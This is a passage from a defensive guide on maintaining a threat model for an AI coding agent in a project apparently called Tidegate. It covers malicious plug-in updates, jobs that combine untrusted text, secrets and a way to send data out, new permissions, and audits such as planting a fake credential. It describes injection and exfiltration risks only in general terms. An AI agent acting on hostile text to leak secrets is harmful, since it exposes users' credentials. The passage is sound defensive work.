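A new tool gives the agent another source of text and perhaps another way to send data out. Czarniak warns that a harmless plug-in can later receive a malicious update, so Tidegate should treat each update as a new tool unless it has pinned the version. The maintainer then rechecks whether any set of connected jobs combines untrusted text, secrets and a way to send data out.

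A new permission calls for a revision even if it lasts only a day. Whoever grants it should first add it to the diagram and check which threats move up the ranking.

A new source of reports can undermine rules written for the old ones. If a fuzzing service sent crash reports directly to the agent, misleading prose would be less of a concern, but the maintainer would no longer start each repair. The crash reports might also use up the weekly limit before the agent reached any user's report.

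The maintainer should also revise the threat model after an incident or a failed test. ETSI's standard requires threat modelling to cover the risks of any new or changed setting. A small project could limit this to settings that affect something on its diagram. Usually only a few rows need revision, but Tidegate should still read the whole document every six months, since some relevant changes happen at other companies.

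### How to tell whether anyone uses it

A reviewer can start by comparing one trust boundary on the diagram with the system's actual settings, because even careful descriptions of controls contain mistakes. Yan rechecked the study's table of Claude Code's controls and found that one entry described a setting as restricting the agent to certain folders, when it actually gives the agent access to extra ones. The mistake didn't affect the study's results, but a project that relied on such an entry would have widened the agent's access while trying to limit it.

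The reviewer can next check the project's history. If people use the threat model, some pull requests and permission requests will mention it, and at least one will have changed because of it. The test records should have dates and include some failures. Two years without a failure suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody runs them. Accepted risks that are past their review dates are also a bad sign. The reviewer can also ask each responsible person to name their rules without looking at the document.

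The most direct way to check whether a project is using its threat model is to break a rule on purpose. With the maintainer's permission, the reviewer puts a fake credential on the agent's machine and waits to see who notices and how long it takes. If nobody has noticed by the next scheduled test, the project isn't using its threat model, even if someone edited the file recently.
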